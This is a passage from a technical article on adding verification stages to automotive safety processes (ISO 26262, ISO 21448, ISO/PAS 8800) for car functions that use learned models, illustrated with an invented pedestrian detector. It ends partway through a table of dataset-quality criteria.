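# Extra verification stages for car systems that contain a learned model

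## How safety-critical car software is developed, and what a learned model changes

Many functions in a modern car can brake, steer or accelerate without the driver. Their software is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure someone. Car makers develop it in a fixed sequence called the V-model, which pairs each specification step with a test at the same level of detail. The sequence evolved for programs that engineers write line by line. A growing number of car functions also contain a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. This is usually a neural network that finds pedestrians, vehicles or lane markings in camera images.

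Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system are right for the real use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. A brake controller that stops the car in 20 m, as required, passes verification, but it fails validation if real traffic calls for 15 m.

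### From hazard analysis to vehicle test

The main safety standard for this work is ISO 26262. Its second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), uses the V-model as the reference process. Long before anyone writes code, engineers define the function and its boundaries. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, listing the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and rating the risk of each. For every hazard that matters, they set a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement that counters it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe the next steps as successive refinement, in which safety goals become functional requirements, then technical requirements, then separate requirements for hardware and software.

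The risk rating is called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and runs from A (least stringent) to D. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) lists its three inputs as the probability that the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, the driver's ability to control the outcome, and the severity of the harm. Brakes that could lock on at motorway speed would be rated ASIL D, because cars reach that speed on almost every drive, hardly any driver could control the outcome, and it could kill. If any one of the three estimates were a class lower, the level would be C. The level determines how much work the developer must do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the only error-handling mechanism the standard's 2011 edition highly recommends at ASIL C is graceful degradation, in which the system falls back to a reduced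 service. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

As ISO summarises it, the software part of the standard starts with software safety requirements and moves down through architectural design to the design and coding of single units. It then goes back up through unit verification and integration to tests of the embedded software. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) pairs the levels in the same way. Integration tests check the software against the architecture, and software verification tests check it against the safety requirements. The table uses invented details to trace an ordinary emergency brake from the top of the V to the bottom.

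| Design step (going down) | Example for an emergency brake | Matching test (going up) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car brakes for an imminent collision and does not brake without cause | Vehicle tests on track and road |
| System requirement | The brakes reach full pressure within 0.3 s of a command | Tests of hardware and software together |
| Software safety requirement | The software commands braking when time to collision falls below a set value | Tests of the complete software on its target computer |
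| Software architecture | The distance module passes a new value to the braking logic every 20 ms | Integration tests |
| Unit design and code | A function divides distance by closing speed to get time to collision | Unit tests |

The bottom row shows why the method works well for conventional code. A tester feeds the function a distance of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s and expects 2 s. Another test sets the closing speed to zero and expects a defined output instead of a program crash. A colleague reads the code against the design. A tool reports branch coverage, the percentage of the program's branches that the tests have executed, where each if-statement has two branches. When a test fails, someone finds the bug and fixes it.

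Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying principle that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. Without having to measure how often the finished program fails, the developer shows that the specification is complete, that each design step agrees with the one above it, and that the tests match. These results go into a safety case, a documented argument that traces the implemented software back to the hazards.

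### Harm from faults, and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a programming error. The scope of its concept phase excludes nominal performance, which is how well the system works when nothing has malfunctioned. This leaves out many of the ways a function that senses the car's surroundings can fail. For example, a working camera feeding a bug-free program can still fail to detect a person in dark clothing against a dark hedge.

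A second standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of harm. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), or SOTIF, deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency may lie in the specification, for instance when nobody has written down what the car should do about an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as with a sensor whose range is too short. Either kind leads to danger only when a triggering condition in the traffic scene activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, even though no component has failed. ISO adds that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning, and that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe.

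The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not sharp. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, and separates them mainly because the countermeasures differ. A rough test is whether a repair would restore the function to its design. It would for a loose camera connector, which falls under ISO 26262, but not for headlight glare on a wet lens, which falls under ISO 21448. An emergency brake has to satisfy both standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI systems in conjunction with them.

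Whether an insufficiency matters depends on where the car will drive. Developers therefore specify an operational design domain, or ODD, which ISO defines as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. The National Academies give the example of a system designed only for freeways in daytime and good weather. A car with that system leaves its ODD when fog comes down, even if it is still on the same freeway.

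### Training, validation and test data

A learned model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the model's outputs agree with the correct answers that people have supplied for a set of examples, the training data. For a pedestrian detector, each example is an image in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian.

Developers keep two other sets of data out of this fitting. They use the validation data to choose between variants of the model, which may differ in network layout, training time or the minimum score at which a detection counts. They save the test data for the end, to estimate how often the finished model errs on images that were not used to develop it. They keep the sets separate because a model can overfit, meaning it learns incidental details of its training images. Choosing between variants has a similar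 effect. If a team tries fifty variants on one set of images and keeps the best, that variant's score on those images will overstate how well it performs on new ones.

In machine learning, "validation" is a tuning step inside development, and a good validation score shows that one variant did better than others on a particular set of images. Under ISO 21448, validation is the assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. A supplier who tells a car maker that a detector "has passed validation" could mean either. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system named SMIRK, avoids this ambiguity by labelling its datasets development data, internal test data and verification data.

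### The running example

The example used from here on is an invented pedestrian detector with invented numbers. It has one camera behind the windscreen. A neural network draws boxes around the people in each image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold and the person is in the car's path, conventional software triggers emergency braking. The operational design domain (ODD) covers urban and suburban roads at up to 60 km/h, by day and by night, dry or in rain, but excludes fog and snow. The developer's central requirement is that the detector miss at most 1% of pedestrians within 40 m in each of four conditions (dry day, rainy day, dry night and rainy night).

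The 40 m figure comes from the car's stopping distance. At 60 km/h the car covers 16.7 m every second. If detection and the build-up of brake pressure take half a second, the car travels 8.3 m before it slows. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of 5 m/s², it then needs another 16.7² / (2 × 5) ≈ 27.8 m to stop. The total is about 36 m, which a small margin brings to 40 m.

The limit applies to each condition separately because night rain makes up only 4% of driving, so an overall average can hide a high miss rate there. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in night rain and 0.5% everywhere else, and that the number of pedestrians in each condition is proportional to the amount of driving. The overall miss rate is then 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.88%, which would meet the limit despite the 10% miss rate in night rain.

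SMIRK is a useful real counterpart to the invented detector, although it runs only in simulation and its developers state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Its limit on missed pedestrians is looser, at 7% within 50 m. Its developers also had to decide what to count, since a camera sees the same person many times. One of their requirements is that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 m may go undetected in more than one image. For the invented detector, each encounter with a pedestrian counts once.

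### Where the V-model has nothing to test against

The upper steps stay much the same when a system contains a learned model. SMIRK's developers found two hazards, which also apply to the invented detector: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as severe and barely controllable. Such ratings lead to safety goals, system requirements and an architecture with a camera interface, a detector and braking logic. The braking logic is ordinary code and can go through review and unit tests like the division in the table, so the difficulties begin with the unit that contains the network.

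To design that unit in the ordinary way, developers would have to specify what a pedestrian looks like. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement at a higher level, and Salay and colleagues accept that developers can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. But one level down, a programmer needs a rule that sorts every possible patch of image into pedestrian or not, and nobody has such a rule. People can recognise a child half hidden by a parked van without being able to say which pixels they relied on, and there is evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly and that examples have to supply the rest. People who label images have the same difficulty. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, list unclear class definitions among the recurring problems of industrial labelling, and give the example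 of distinguishing a pedestrian from a pedestrian's reflection.

The training data is in a sense the specification of a learned model, but a poor one. The rule "divide distance by closing speed" covers every pair of inputs except those with a closing speed of zero, which the designer handles separately. A million labelled images specify answers for only those images, and for everything else the developer relies on the assumption that similar images will get similar answers. For this reason, the National Academies call this kind of specification always incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki add that training cannot replace verification, because training itself produces agreement with the training set. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to assumptions, which are stated in a conventional design but implicit in a learned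 system's architecture and data.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports simulations that varied pedestrian size and found that detection failed systematically for children. Any engineer who reads "pedestrian" in a requirement takes it to include children, but no step in the ordinary development sequence ensures that the data includes them.

Reviewing the finished unit does not help much either, because the weights contain no rule that a person can read. Borg and colleagues write that a state-of-the-art network in 2018 had hundreds of millions of weights, and conclude that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute practically all of its code. Measured coverage is then close to 100%, even though the test has not shown whether the network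 can detect pedestrians. According to Salay and colleagues, training can give a different result even on the same data, and two models that behave alike may differ widely inside. An engineer who changes one line of code can often limit the new checks to what that line affects, but retraining leaves no single changed line to which the checks could be limited.

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the loss. They took the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and calculated the share that remains usable:

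| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The detector lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation. They did not score that combination, but it is presumably worse than the case in either row. The figures depend on judgements about which methods apply, and they predate the 2018 edition. In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the techniques for single units do not apply to learned models. Some of these losses are harmless, such as a ban on reusing variable names, which a neural network does not need, but losing the ability to inspect the logic is much more serious.

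That leaves testing, but test results mean something different for a learned model. A failed unit test of the division function proves a bug, but one missed pedestrian doesn't prove that the detector breaks its requirement, which allows it to miss 1%. Correctness is now a rate, which the developer can only estimate from a sample. Suppose the test data holds 5,000 encounters with pedestrians, collected in proportion to driving, and only 200 of them come from night rain. A detector that truly misses 2% in night rain, twice the limit, will miss two or fewer of those 200 in nearly one test out of four, and appear to comply. Even with no misses, the developer would need about 300 independent encounters to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Salay and colleagues add that the true error rate describes an unlimited run of inputs, so a particular car, which meets a finite number, may do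 worse.

ISO 21448 covers cases where a detector is inadequate without being broken. But the draft that Salay and Czarnecki examined in 2018 dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle-level tests, and had no counterpart to the detailed software steps of ISO 26262. A vehicle test can reveal that the car failed to brake for a pedestrian, but it comes late in development and covers few pedestrians.

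In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), including co-authors from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, argue that much of the strain on the V-model comes from the open road rather than from machine learning, because developers cannot foresee every situation whatever technique they use. They seem to be right about the specification. A hand-written detector would meet the same reflections and half-hidden children, and its programmers would also lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. The argument is weaker when it comes to inspecting the unit itself, because an engineer can find and correct the condition in hand-written code that rejects small figures, but cannot read a learned model this way. Nolte and colleagues accept this difference. They treat the model's opacity as an obstacle to the structural checks that engineers apply to other components, and they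 count the dataset's labels and coverage among the problems specific to AI.

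## Which stages have been proposed, and why existing ones may not suffice

The case for adding stages to the V-model rests on four claims about learned models: data takes the place of a specification, test results are statistical, a model produces an output even for inputs it cannot handle, and driving conditions change after release. A stage here means a planned activity with defined inputs, a method, a recorded result and an acceptance criterion. The acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that the developer sets in advance and the result must meet.

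An engineer can answer each claim by arguing that the existing stages are enough if they include new methods. This position is reasonable, since Salay and colleagues in 2017 recommended ways to adapt ISO 26262 itself, and the National Academies work out what each phase of the V-model involves when a component is learned.

### Data in place of a specification

In ordinary development, colleagues review the software requirements before anyone designs a unit. If training data partly replaces those requirements, it needs a comparable review. An engineer who wants to keep the existing stages could treat the dataset as another requirements document, with version control, an inspection and a signed record.

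Checking a dataset image by image does not reveal its worst defects. Suppose the detector's training data holds a million images and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each. The review takes about 2,800 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work, and shows only whether each label fits its image. If just 300 of the images show children at night, all 300 may still be labelled perfectly. To find the gap, someone has to count the images by lighting and by the age of the people shown, then compare the counts with a target derived from the ODD.

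The timing differs too, because the check is most useful before training starts. Removing a flaw from the data after that means training the model again. A company could still call all this requirements review, but it could not use the ordinary review method.

### Results that are rates

ISO 26262 already sets statistical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at ASIL D. A test team could likewise give the detector's unit test a sample size and a confidence level. In night rain, the 1% limit would require about 300 independent encounters without a miss.

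"Independent" is the hard part. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives statistical bounds on failure probability and lists what can upset them: vehicle data may cluster by route and weather, failures may be correlated, and conditions may shift. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for clustering. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and observations in the same group have correlation ρ, they are worth only about

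n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 300 encounters come from 30 rainy nights with ten encounters each, and ρ is 0.3. They are then worth 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81. With no misses among 81 encounters, the developer can rule out only a miss rate above 3.6%.

A test team can learn to plan for this, so the objection holds up to this point. But however large the sample, a miss rate leaves out information that the braking logic depends on. For example, two detectors can both miss 1% of pedestrians, but one scores most of those people just below the threshold, so the car could pre-charge its brakes at a lower score, while the other scores them near zero, as if the road were empty. The miss rate also depends on the threshold. If an engineer raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, the same model will miss at least as many pedestrians as before, and probably more. Passing the test therefore doesn't establish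 whether the scores can be trusted or how much the result depends on the settings.

### Answers to unsuitable inputs

The division function in the emergency brake can return an error when the closing speed is zero, but the detector has no equivalent error. It returns a list of boxes even for an image of dense fog or one taken through a muddy lens, and if that list is empty, it is identical to the output for an empty road.

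Safety engineers already use plausibility checks, which are small programs that reject impossible values. *MANNHEIM* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the German research project AutoDevSafeOps, formally defines several. Its range check, for instance, requires a value to stay between a lower and an upper limit at all times. In this approach, the developer adds the check to the architecture as a monitor and tests it like any other component.

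The limits for a distance reading come from the sensor's data sheet. No data sheet gives such limits for images, because the pixels of a foggy image all have permitted brightness values, just like those of a clear one. The developer has to derive the limit from a reference dataset, so any errors in that dataset also affect the monitor. If a camera with a slowly clouding lens recorded both the training data and the reference data, the monitor will accept clouded images as normal.

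*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a systematic review, describes this route from a faulty source into the reference data and the finished model. Monitoring during operation is the largest family of methods in the review, which concludes that monitoring is necessary but cannot provide complete evidence about earlier steps. This conclusion is plausible, but it combines separate studies of faulty data and of monitoring, and no single study followed a defect all the way through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which covers the detection of inputs unlike those in the training data, also connects design and operation. In its lifecycle, monitoring confirms that assumptions from the design phase still hold, so somebody must have written those assumptions down.

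### A road that changes

Drift is change over time in the inputs, in how often each class occurs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It can occur when cities introduce new crossings or people start riding electric scooters. Drift also affects hand-written software, and the industry already has procedures for it. Klöss and colleagues note that standards for automated systems call for systematic feedback from vehicles in use. A developer could add a measure of drift to that feedback without changing the V-model.

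However, such feedback starts only after release and depends on someone noticing a problem. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car records no fault because it never detected the person. Tests can also reveal weaknesses before release. In *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2025) trained a traffic-sign detector on images from a driving simulator. They tested it on ordinary images and on 600 images with changed sign shapes, altered daylight and added noise. Accuracy fell from 99% on the ordinary images to 81% on the altered ones. The accuracy of a second, smaller network, which only classified signs already cut out of the image, fell from 99% to 95%.

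The two networks performed almost equally on ordinary images, so a conventional test would not have shown that one's performance would fall far more than the other's when the images changed. The experiment supports testing a model's response to change in advance, but it does not show how fast real roads change, because the researchers made all the changes themselves and at once. The claim that the industry needs a new stage after release is weaker, because field feedback already exists.

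### When a method should become a stage

All four claims identify work that the ordinary V-model leaves out, but none proves that this work needs its own stages. The best reason for separate stages is the practical one that they make omissions easier to notice. ISO 26262 presents many of its techniques in tables of recommended methods, from which a developer can choose a suitable combination and justify it. A single method can be dropped without attracting much attention, whereas a skipped stage leaves a gap in the safety case. However, every stage adds documents and reviews, and two stages that examine the same thing waste effort.

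*Output Type Before Quality* (2026) combines the V-model, the analysis steps of ISO 21448, and AMLAS (a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe) into seven stages with 19 criteria. AMLAS has a single stage for what happens once the model is in use. *Output Type Before Quality* splits it in two because runtime monitoring needs live signals of an anomaly, while an incident investigation has to trace a fault afterwards. By the same reasoning, an activity should be a separate stage if it needs evidence that no other stage produces.

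### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The most complete proposal is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). ISO can publish guidance as a PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, before there is agreement on a full International Standard, and it already lists this one for revision. The specification applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies", where the model's output is not good enough even though nothing has broken.

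For the pedestrian detector, the lifecycle begins when the system engineers give the developer the requirement to miss at most 1% of pedestrians within 40 m. The developer refines it into requirements that manage uncertainty, describe the input space more precisely, limit how often insufficient outputs occur, and set metrics and thresholds. "Rain" might become rainfall of up to 10 mm an hour, and "pedestrian" might become any person taller than 80 cm, on foot or in a wheelchair. The developer then chooses a type of model and supporting measures such as a second sensor, builds the datasets, tests the component, integrates it, and validates the whole AI system.

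A safety analysis uses the test results, and an assurance argument links the safety claim to all the evidence. After release, the developer collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the argument. If the model needs changing, it is re-trained, re-validated, re-approved and then re-deployed.

Within this lifecycle, the data has its own, a small V-model with seven steps: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Suppose the safety analysis finds that having too few children in the data could cause the model to miss children on the road. The developer sets a requirement of 2,000 encounters with children in each of the four conditions, decides which towns and seasons to record in, and then records and labels the images. During verification, the developer counts the encounters and finds 2,000 in each condition. During validation, the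 developer checks whether the encounters are representative, and might discover that most of the children were walking to the same school in the same uniform.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not go into detail on particular techniques such as deep neural networks, which the detector uses. It also does not define how an AI system should reach a given ASIL, according to CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025). Klöss and colleagues count ISO/PAS 8800 among the relevant documents that need extending, and find that ISO 26262 has almost no technical measures for AI components. The questions they consider open include how to measure the safety of training data, how much of the real world the data must cover, and how to treat uncertainty.

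### Three phases tied to the ASIL

Iyenghar, Gracić and Pawelke (2024) propose closing the ASIL gap by adding three phases to ISO 26262: prepare data, train ML model and deploy ML model. The output of each phase must show certain properties, such as robustness, uncertainty handling and interpretability, and they propose methods for each property. Gracić and Pawelke are specialists at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company.

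The link to the ASIL comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which many industry-specific standards build. IEC 61508 grades methods by rigour. Methods at the lowest grade have few or no objective acceptance criteria, those at the middle grade have objective criteria that can give high confidence, and those at the highest grade rely on systematic reasoning such as a proof. According to CARIAD, the more effective the test methods are at achieving the desired properties, the higher the ASIL that the learned model can achieve.

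To check how the trained detector handles uncertainty, for example, an engineer could look through a few hundred missed pedestrians and judge whether their scores seem sensible. The engineer could instead measure how far the scores differ from the actual hit rate in each of the four conditions, and compare the difference with a limit set beforehand. The second method is more rigorous under the IEC 61508 grading, so it would support a higher level.

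The proposal covers only ASIL A and B, which could be a problem for an emergency brake. Under the rating table in ISO 26262, ghost braking is rated ASIL C if it causes severe injuries, is difficult to control and can occur in everyday driving. ISO 26262 allows the developer to split the requirement between two independent elements, one at level B and one at level A. The invented detector has a single camera, so this would mean adding something like a radar.

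A scheme that sets the amount of testing by ASIL alone would also pass over components rated QM ("quality management"), to which no ASIL requirement applies, even if their errors could cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) examines learned perception components with this rating. Its example is a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 gave a QM rating, but a separate analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard that could cause severe injury.

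CARIAD cites two developers at Volkswagen as evidence that the three phases help in practice. One reports that the method helped to find and document "white spots" in the data selection, and the other expects less time-consuming testing in the vehicle. Both developers work in the same corporate group as CARIAD, and CARIAD gives no comparison with a project that did not use the method.

### From a single V to a loop

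The classical V-model has a beginning and an end, so it suits a learned model poorly if each batch of field data leads to a new version. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) propose an "iterative data-based V-model" that a developer can repeat. They base it on a comparison of three existing processes.

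The German research project VVM keeps a single V-model and organises it around driving scenarios, which divide the open world into test spaces of manageable size. Waymo, the robotaxi company, works in repeated rounds, and Ullrich and colleagues interpret each round as two V-models in succession, one for the development process and one for the product. Waymo treats its safety figures as predictions before release and compares them with what happened afterwards.

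Tesla's "data engine" starts with a model trained on an initial dataset. The model runs in customers' cars without controlling them, while more than 200 triggers flag moments when it seems to be wrong. Software labels the recordings, engineers add the failures to the tests, and Tesla retrains the model and repeats the cycle. This process efficiently finds rare cases, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress, but it does not determine when a version is safe enough to take control of the car. Ullrich and colleagues remark that Tesla has not published its safety argument for that step.

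Their own model formalises the repeated passes and the use of real and synthetic data, but the safety argument is deliberately left to each developer. The model shows where data enters the process and where it loops back to an earlier step, but not how much data a team needs, such as how many rainy nights to record.

AutoDevSafeOps goes into more detail. The project ran for three years from October 2022 and adapted DevOps, a way of working in which the same cycle covers development and operation, to safety-critical car software. Its process has seven phases: plan, create, verify, package, configure, release and monitor. An update to the pedestrian detector could pass through them like this:

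1. In the plan phase, a step named "Impact Analysis for AI" estimates how far the data has drifted and what that does to the network. It also compares difficult images from the road with the ODD to decide what new data the model needs.
2. In the create phase, engineers assemble the new dataset, train the network and build a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.
3. In the verify phase, they run simulations, test the network against small disturbances and can insert artificial drift into sensor data.
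4. The package, configure and release phases bundle the update and install it, if necessary in shadow mode, where the new model runs without controlling the car.
5. In the monitor phase, the car collects difficult images and signs of drift, which go back to the plan phase.

Klöss and colleagues tried the process on four use cases. They also matched the project's more than 80 tools and methods to the evidence required by four existing standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. This match depends on the tools being developed further and qualified for safety work. The steps in the process are optional, so a developer could follow it and leave out the impact analysis for AI.

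### Guidance on process quality and on testing

Automotive SPICE, from the German car industry association VDA, is a framework for assessing how well a supplier organises its work. Assessors rate each process on a scale from 0 to 5. Version 4.0, published in 2023, added four machine learning processes (requirements analysis, architecture, training and model testing) and a supporting process for managing machine learning data. The testing process covers both the trained model and the version derived from it for the vehicle. The two can differ because engineers often compress a network to fit the car's computer.

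A good rating helps a car maker choose a supplier because it shows that the supplier defines data requirements, keeps test data separate and records results. But the rating covers how the supplier works, and a supplier with exemplary records can still deliver a detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in night rain. USCAR, a joint research organisation of American car makers, has written similar guidelines for deep learning, called DL-SPICE. They list everything a developer should produce for a learned component and describe how to verify, validate and maintain it.

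SAE International published *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (J3321) in March 2026. It is an information report without mandatory requirements, and it covers only verification and validation, but it goes further than ISO/PAS 8800 on software tools that use AI. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on these tools, while J3321 includes them wherever they are used in development, for example in automated labelling, data quality checks and the generation of test scenarios.

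Tools used during development can introduce faults that testing misses. For example, if a developer uses a large vision model to label pedestrians and it tends to overlook small children, the training data will teach the detector to overlook them too. If the same tool labelled the test data, the test will not show the problem, because the detector will agree with the labels.

### Finding out what each stage must check

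The proposals all call for checks on data and training, but a developer still has to decide which ones. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering technique for this. A team goes through a product or a production process step by step and asks how each step could go wrong, what the effect would be and whether anyone would notice. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies the technique to machine learning. In effect, it treats the training pipeline as a production process that takes in a dataset and produces a model.

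In the traditional form, the team marks each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three marks is the risk priority number. Suppose labellers tend to skip pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars. The team might give this failure 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 7 for detection, for a risk priority number of 378. If a second person independently labels a sample of the images, the failure becomes easier to detect, and a detection mark of 3 would lower the number to 162.

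The arithmetic needs some caution, because the marks are only rankings. A potentially fatal failure with marks of 9, 2 and 3 scores 54, while a nuisance with marks of 3, 6 and 4 scores 72. A sensible team looks at every failure with a high severity mark, whatever the product. The list is more useful than the numbers, since it connects each possible failure with a check. For the invented detector, part of it could look like this:

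| Pipeline step | Possible failure | Effect on the detector | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record images | Drivers record few rainy nights | More misses in night rain | Count encounters in each condition |
| Label images | Labellers skip half-hidden pedestrians | The model learns to ignore them | Have two people label the same sample |
| Divide the data | Images from one drive end up in both training and test data | The measured miss rate is too low | Compare the sets by drive, place and date |
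| Train the model | The model gives high scores even when it is often wrong | The car brakes for shadows with full confidence | Compare scores with actual hit rates |
| Choose the threshold | Engineers tune it on dry daytime images | Misses increase at night | Vary the threshold and test all four conditions |
| Fit the model to the car's computer | Lower numerical precision shifts the scores | Borderline pedestrians fall below the threshold | Repeat the tests at several levels of precision |
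| Use the model | Fog comes down | The detector reports an empty road | Compare live images with reference data |
| Keep using the model | Electric scooters become common | The detector misses their riders | Test with changed scenes and watch field data |

An FMEA can contain only the failures that the team thinks of, and it gives little information about how often the car will meet the conditions that trigger them. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* outlines a way to add this information by combining an FMEA of the AI with a probabilistic model of the ODD and a model of how the system behaves in its environment. A developer could then judge a weakness in night rain by both its severity and the 4% of driving that takes place in those conditions.

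### Five stages

The checks in the FMEA table fall into five groups: data quality, uncertainty analysis, distribution checks, drift validation and parameter study. None of the lifecycles described above is divided into exactly these five. The summary of IEEE's *AI Meets the V-Model* (2025) argues generally that the V-model can evolve to include AI safely, but lists no stages, and AutoDevSafeOps spreads the work over several of its seven phases. The five groups are therefore best understood as collections of activities that different documents describe under different names, and some have more support than others.

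Data quality has the most counterparts in existing work. It corresponds to the dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, the "prepare data" phase of Iyenghar and colleagues, and data management in Automotive SPICE. For uncertainty analysis, ISO/PAS 8800 includes deriving requirements to manage uncertainty, and Iyenghar and colleagues list uncertainty handling as a desired property.

Distribution checks compare a dataset or a single input with a fixed reference dataset or with the ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a more precise definition of the input space, which gives these checks a basis, and AutoDevSafeOps developed monitors for unfamiliar inputs. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, includes such monitoring in a lifecycle that combines ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Its example is a motor control unit, so the need extends beyond cameras.

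Drift validation draws most directly on AutoDevSafeOps, which has separate tools for inserting drift into data and for detecting it. It also draws on the operation phase of ISO/PAS 8800 and the loop of Ullrich and colleagues.

The parameter study, a planned variation of settings or conditions to measure their effect on safety-relevant results, has the weakest support. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the design of thresholds, but as part of deriving requirements. AutoDevSafeOps carried out a parameter study on path-planning software by reducing the precision of its numbers, and found that a 32-bit fixed-point format kept the position error within 2 cm over 50 m. That software was not a learned model, but the same question arises when engineers compress a network. The argument for making the parameter study a separate stage is that it shows how far a good result depends on the particular settings of the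 test, which the other stages do not show. It could also reasonably be considered a method that belongs in several stages.

The stages depend on one another. A distribution check is only as reliable as its reference dataset, so the developer checks data quality first. Changing a threshold or compressing the network can invalidate the uncertainty analysis, which the developer then has to repeat. The table shows where each stage fits in the V-model for the pedestrian detector.

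| Stage | Question | Input | Method | Output | Place in the V-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Is the dataset correct, complete and suitable for the ODD? | Labelled images, dataset requirements, ODD | Count examples in each condition, relabel samples, search for duplicates | List of defects and an approved version of the dataset | Left side, next to the unit's requirements and before training |
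| Uncertainty analysis | Do the scores show when the model is likely to be wrong? | Trained model, labelled images outside the training data | Compare scores with actual hit rates in each condition | Measured error of the scores and rules for using them | Right side, with unit verification |
| Distribution checks | Does a dataset or a live image match what the model was built for? | Reference dataset, ODD, new data | Measure the difference and compare it with a limit | List of gaps in the data, and a warning signal for the car | Left side for datasets, right side and operation for live images |
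| Drift validation | How does the detector respond when the road changes, and would the developer notice? | Trained model, monitor, altered or more recent recordings | Introduce changes of known size, then measure misses and the delay before an alarm | Loss of performance for each change, alarm limits, rule for retraining | Upper right, with system validation, and again after release |
| Parameter study | Which settings and conditions have the most effect on safety? | Trained model, list of settings with their ranges | Vary them according to a plan and repeat the tests | Safe range for each setting and the most sensitive conditions | From the bottom of the V to integration, before the developer fixes the settings |

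## Data quality: checking the dataset as a safety component

A dataset is good enough for the pedestrian detector if developers can justify using it to train the model, or to measure how many pedestrians the model misses within its ODD. Quality therefore depends on the use, so the same million images may be good enough for detecting cars but not children. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* traces two older definitions of data quality, fitness for use and agreement with the real world. A dataset can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, an accurate box around a pedestrian in snow agrees with the real world but is no use to a detector whose ODD excludes snow.

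ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties of a dataset, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Some overlap, and six parts are enough for the detector. The criteria in the table are invented.

| Part | Example of a defect | Measurement | Acceptance criterion |
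|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | A box encloses only a pedestrian's legs | Experts check a random sample of boxes | At most 1% of boxes wrong |
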